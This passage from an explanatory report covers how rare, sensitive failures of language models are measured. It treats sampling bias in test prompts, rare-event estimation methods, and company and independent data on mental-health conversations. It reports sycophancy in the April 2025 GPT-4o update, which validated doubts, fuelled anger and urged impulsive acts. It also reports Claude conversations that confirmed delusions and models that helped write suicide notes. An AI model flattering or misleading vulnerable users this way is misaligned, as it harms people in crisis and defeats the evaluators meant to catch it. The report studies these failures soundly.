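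Popularity-biased sampling breaks this assumption. In the earlier example, people with violent partners make 0.2% of real requests, but their requests pass the filter at a tenth of the usual rate. A test of 1,000 prompts then has an 82% chance of containing none of their requests. If the model gives dangerous advice in 30% of its answers to them, a deployment of 100,000 prompts would include about 200 such requests and produce about 60 dangerous answers. The table's forecast of the risk from the single worst prompt, made without these requests, is 2.1%. The ten highest scores could lie exactly on a straight line without revealing the problem, just as the Good–Turing estimator does not reveal requests that a filter has removed.

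Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release. These sources would be much better than a forum, but people who join a trial may not ask their most private questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that a change in the distribution of prompts, whether or not users intend it, can make catastrophic failures significantly more common in deployment.

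### Stating the distribution of prompts

Another approach is to define the distribution of test prompts exactly, so that it is clear what a failure rate refers to. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RareTrap, which draws 200 random numbers and uses the embeddings of a small surrogate language model to turn them into a sequence of 40 tokens. The same procedure can produce prompts for any model, including those available only through a company's website or software. However, nothing in the procedure makes the prompts resemble what people ask.

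RareTrap estimates small probabilities by working towards them in stages. To find how often the model Qwen3-14B writes an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, the researchers began with 1,000 random prompts. The tenth with the longest answers all produced at least 440 tokens. They generated variations on those prompts, keeping only variations that also passed 440, and found that the top tenth of this group reached 645. After another round of variations, about 33% of the prompts reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of the three shares:

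0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33 = 0.0033, or 0.33%

This took 2,800 prompts. A purely random sample of that size would have included about nine such answers, so biased sampling needs only modestly fewer prompts here, but the difference grows as the event becomes rarer.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models for extremely long or repetitive answers. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for extremely long ones. Changing the surrogate changes the distribution of prompts, which shifted some estimates by nearly a factor of 100. The table shows results for two recent models on prompts from two surrogates.

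| Failure and model | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Long answers, Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Repetition, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Repetition, Qwen3.8-27B | 5.0% | 0.09% |

Qwen3.8-27B repeated itself more than 50 times as often with one set of prompts as with the other. A failure rate depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts, so neither figure is the model's true failure rate. The order of the two models stayed the same for both kinds of failure when the prompts changed. This fits the WildChat finding that rankings can be more stable than rates across sets of prompts, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

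Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often a failure occurs in deployment. A developer could use them to check whether a new version is less prone to endless answers, but not to predict how many users will receive one. The behaviours they measured are easy to score by counting words. Judging whether an answer endangers someone with a violent partner would require a reliable grader as well as realistic prompts.

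Other recent methods estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a particular prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) generates many answers at once and repeatedly shifts effort towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that triggers a failure does not show how often the failure happens, which is true of all adversarial testing. These methods could measure more precisely how a model responds to the question about the contraceptive pill, but only once somebody has thought of asking it.

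### Oversampling rare requests on purpose

A biased sample can give accurate estimates if the evaluator knows the bias. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could deliberately include more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct the totals to account for this. The correction is importance weighting again, and it is more reliable here because the evaluator chooses the selection probabilities instead of guessing them.

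Suppose a company has a log of 10 million conversations, of which 20,000 are with people who have violent partners. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 200 of them. If the model fails in 5% of these conversations, the estimate of that rate would typically be off by about 1.5 percentage points. If the company instead used a classifier to find such conversations and included 5,000 of them in the sample, the typical error would fall to about 0.3 points. To estimate the overall failure rate, the company would then count each of the 5,000 as 4 conversations and each of the other 95,000 as about 105.

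The classifier would miss some conversations, especially those where the person only hints at what is happening. The company would sample these from the general pool at the lower rate and give each one the larger weight. The overall estimate would still be correct on average, though a few such cases could make it noisy. It would not account for temporary chats that never entered the log.

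## What deployed assistants show about user approval and sensitive conversations

Developers can ask users to rate a deployed assistant's answers, usually with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. At OpenAI and Anthropic, user approval has been a poor guide to how an assistant behaves in uncommon, sensitive conversations. This is only indirect evidence about choosing prompts by popularity, since users were rating answers rather than prompts. It is relevant because an average over all users, like a dataset of popular questions, gives very little weight to a small group with unusual needs.

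### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it tried to please users not just by flattering them but also by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. This would do little harm to someone who wanted comments on a poem, but it could seriously harm someone in a manic episode.

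During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals, which measure such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. In a simplified version with only two signals, the total is

reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

where w is the weight on user feedback. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours the candid answer if w is below 0.2 and the flattering one if w is above it, so a small change in the weights can reverse the result.

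OpenAI believes that something like this happened. The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. ChatGPT users don't see one another's ratings, so the herding found in forum votes can't be the reason they favoured agreeable answers. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

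### Why the tests favoured the update

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision.

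An A/B test can easily miss harm to a small group. Suppose approval rises from 80% to 81% among most users but falls from 80% to 40% among the 0.2% who are in crisis. Overall approval still rises, to 80.9%. People in crisis may not even dislike the harmful answers, which would make the harm harder to detect.

The choice of test conversations probably mattered too. OpenAI tested answers about suicide and health, but the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it had not made this a primary focus. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, its investigators monitored real use for fraud and foreign influence operations but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. Testing more personal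 conversations might have exposed the fault, but only if someone had graded the answers for sycophancy.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The company then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before release. Deployment Simulation, the method of replaying real conversations, came later and could reveal a change of this kind without exposing users to it.

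### How many users show signs of a crisis

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often three kinds of sensitive conversation occur. Platformer, a technology newsletter, used a figure of 800 million weekly users to convert the estimated shares of users into numbers of people.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
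|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people belong to more than one row, so the numbers can't be added. The two suicide figures also measure slightly different things, because the share of messages includes implicit signs and the share of users counts only explicit ones. None of these figures is a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and some may have received good advice.

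OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but gave no new estimates of the shares who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. By September, weekly users had passed one billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the earlier shares, about 700,000 people would show signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning.

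Even so, a random sample of 20,000 messages would include only about ten with signs of suicidal thinking and two with signs of psychosis or mania, far fewer than the roughly 250 examples that produced most of the improvement in Pham and colleagues' experiment.

### Why such small shares are hard to measure

OpenAI has to find these conversations automatically, and a detector that is almost always right can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 in a million messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it flags 90 real cases and about 1,000 others. A company that counted the flagged messages would overestimate the true share about elevenfold.

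OpenAI could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would need to know their rate very precisely. If it assumed that the detector flags 0.1% of ordinary messages and the real rate was 0.11%, the corrected estimate would be about 211 per million, more than twice the true figure. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people who only hint at what is wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

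Judging the answers is also difficult. When clinicians rated whether a response was desirable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the responses were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time.

### Retraining with clinicians

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI improve the model. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, and others rated the model's responses or analysed them in detail. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses in each kind of conversation, and used them to train the model and measure the results. The table shows the changes it reported in October 2025.

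| Subject | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Share of responses that passed automated tests | Fall in undesired responses as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

The first two columns of results compare the new GPT-5 with an earlier version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, so the results aren't directly comparable. The new model did better in every comparison, so its responses probably improved by OpenAI's standards.

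The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI gave only relative changes for real use, so a fall of 65% could mean that undesired responses went from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

The automated tests are also biased towards a new model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models did not yet respond ideally. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing any prompt, and a tester keeps only the prompts it failed. On a second run, the same model would pass about 80% of them. Real failures are less random than that, but this effect may explain some of the gain from 27% to 92%.

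During the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks and sent some sensitive conversations to safer models. These measures may have contributed to the fall seen in real use, along with training. The retraining is still consistent with the experiments that added rare examples, since OpenAI supplied both prompts and expert answers on subjects where its model had done badly. But it does not show that choosing prompts by popularity caused the original weakness.

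### Claude conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. They measured it instead of actual disempowerment because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values or does afterwards.

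The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. In a check against human ratings, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating.

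Severe potential for false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a delusion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. The other two severe forms were rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or an immediate danger. The exact rates are uncertain because ratings within one level of a human's can still confuse severe cases with the more numerous moderate ones.

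About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A test set with the same mix as real use would therefore consist largely of conversations in which this problem is rare.

### How users rated those conversations

Sharma and colleagues also analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

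Ratings were also above average when there were signs that someone had actually adopted a false belief. They were well below average when someone had acted against their own values or accepted a judgement that was not their own. The researchers identified many of those cases by expressions of regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Users can penalise only the harm they notice, so a person who now believes in a conspiracy against them has no reason to press thumbs-down.

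High approval does not prove that users preferred the harmful part of an answer. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Some may have approved because they got the ready-made message they wanted. Users also chose which conversations to rate, so the ratings may not represent conversations in general, a weakness they share with Yahoo's song ratings.

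The researchers then tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to an assistant. They used 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 answers to each, and selected the one the reward model scored highest. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change the share of selected answers that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset the effect of user approval. If so, thumbs-up ratings do the most damage when other signals are too weak to balance them, as OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o. However, the model that graded the answers was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect.

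### Long conversations, memory and policy

Bad answers in sensitive conversations may have causes unrelated to votes or rare prompts, such as the length of the conversation. Most of the Claude conversations that could create false beliefs grew worse as they went on, with the user building on each of Claude's confirmations. In some groups, these conversations ran to 50 exchanges or more. OpenAI treated long conversations as a separate problem and built a test for them. It estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable on this test.

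OpenAI had some warning about long sessions. The Khaleej Times article reports that a March 2025 study by OpenAI and MIT had troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break, but some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not act on the idea until months later. Forum datasets mostly contain one question with separate answers, so they would not prepare a model for hundreds of messages from the same person, no matter how the builder chose the questions.

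ChatGPT's memory feature lets it use information from a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. If memory stores a user's delusion, the model could bring it up again in a new conversation, and changing the training prompts would not remove the stored memory.

Developers' policy decisions also affect how assistants behave. OpenAI chose the reward signals, decided that sycophancy did not need its own test, and released the update despite its testers' doubts. Developers also have to decide how a model should respond to a request for a story about suicide, which may come from a novelist or from someone planning suicide.

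A change in who gives ratings could also create a false trend. In the rated Claude conversations, disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues suggest that better models may have led to fewer complaints about simple mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and the number of other conversations then falls by half, the worrying share rises from 5% to 9.5% even though there are still only 50 worrying conversations. The researchers could not determine the cause, but a change in topics does not fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within the riskiest topics.

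### Checking the companies' figures

Companies can see conversations that nobody else can, so their reports are good evidence that a problem exists, especially when they admit a mistake. The reports are weaker evidence of how much a problem has shrunk, because OpenAI wrote the definitions, chose the tests and measured the results, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement on private conversations. The reports also don't isolate causes, since the companies changed several things at once or only observed what users did.

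Independent tests support OpenAI's claim that responses have improved, and they found improvement at other companies too. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 versions of AI models and simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These percentages are not rates in real use, because Transluce designed many of the 157 simulated users as difficult cases. It also tested the older models through the interface for software developers, where they may have behaved differently than in the companies' apps.

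The remaining failures often occurred when a request looked like an ordinary task. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. People commonly write farewell notes when they leave a job, so a model could mistake a rare request for a suicide note for one of these.

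Safety also depends on systems outside the model. ChatGPT's parental controls, introduced in September 2025, are supposed to notify parents when a teenager may be in danger. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that these alerts did not work as intended. Testing only the model's answers would not reveal such a failure.
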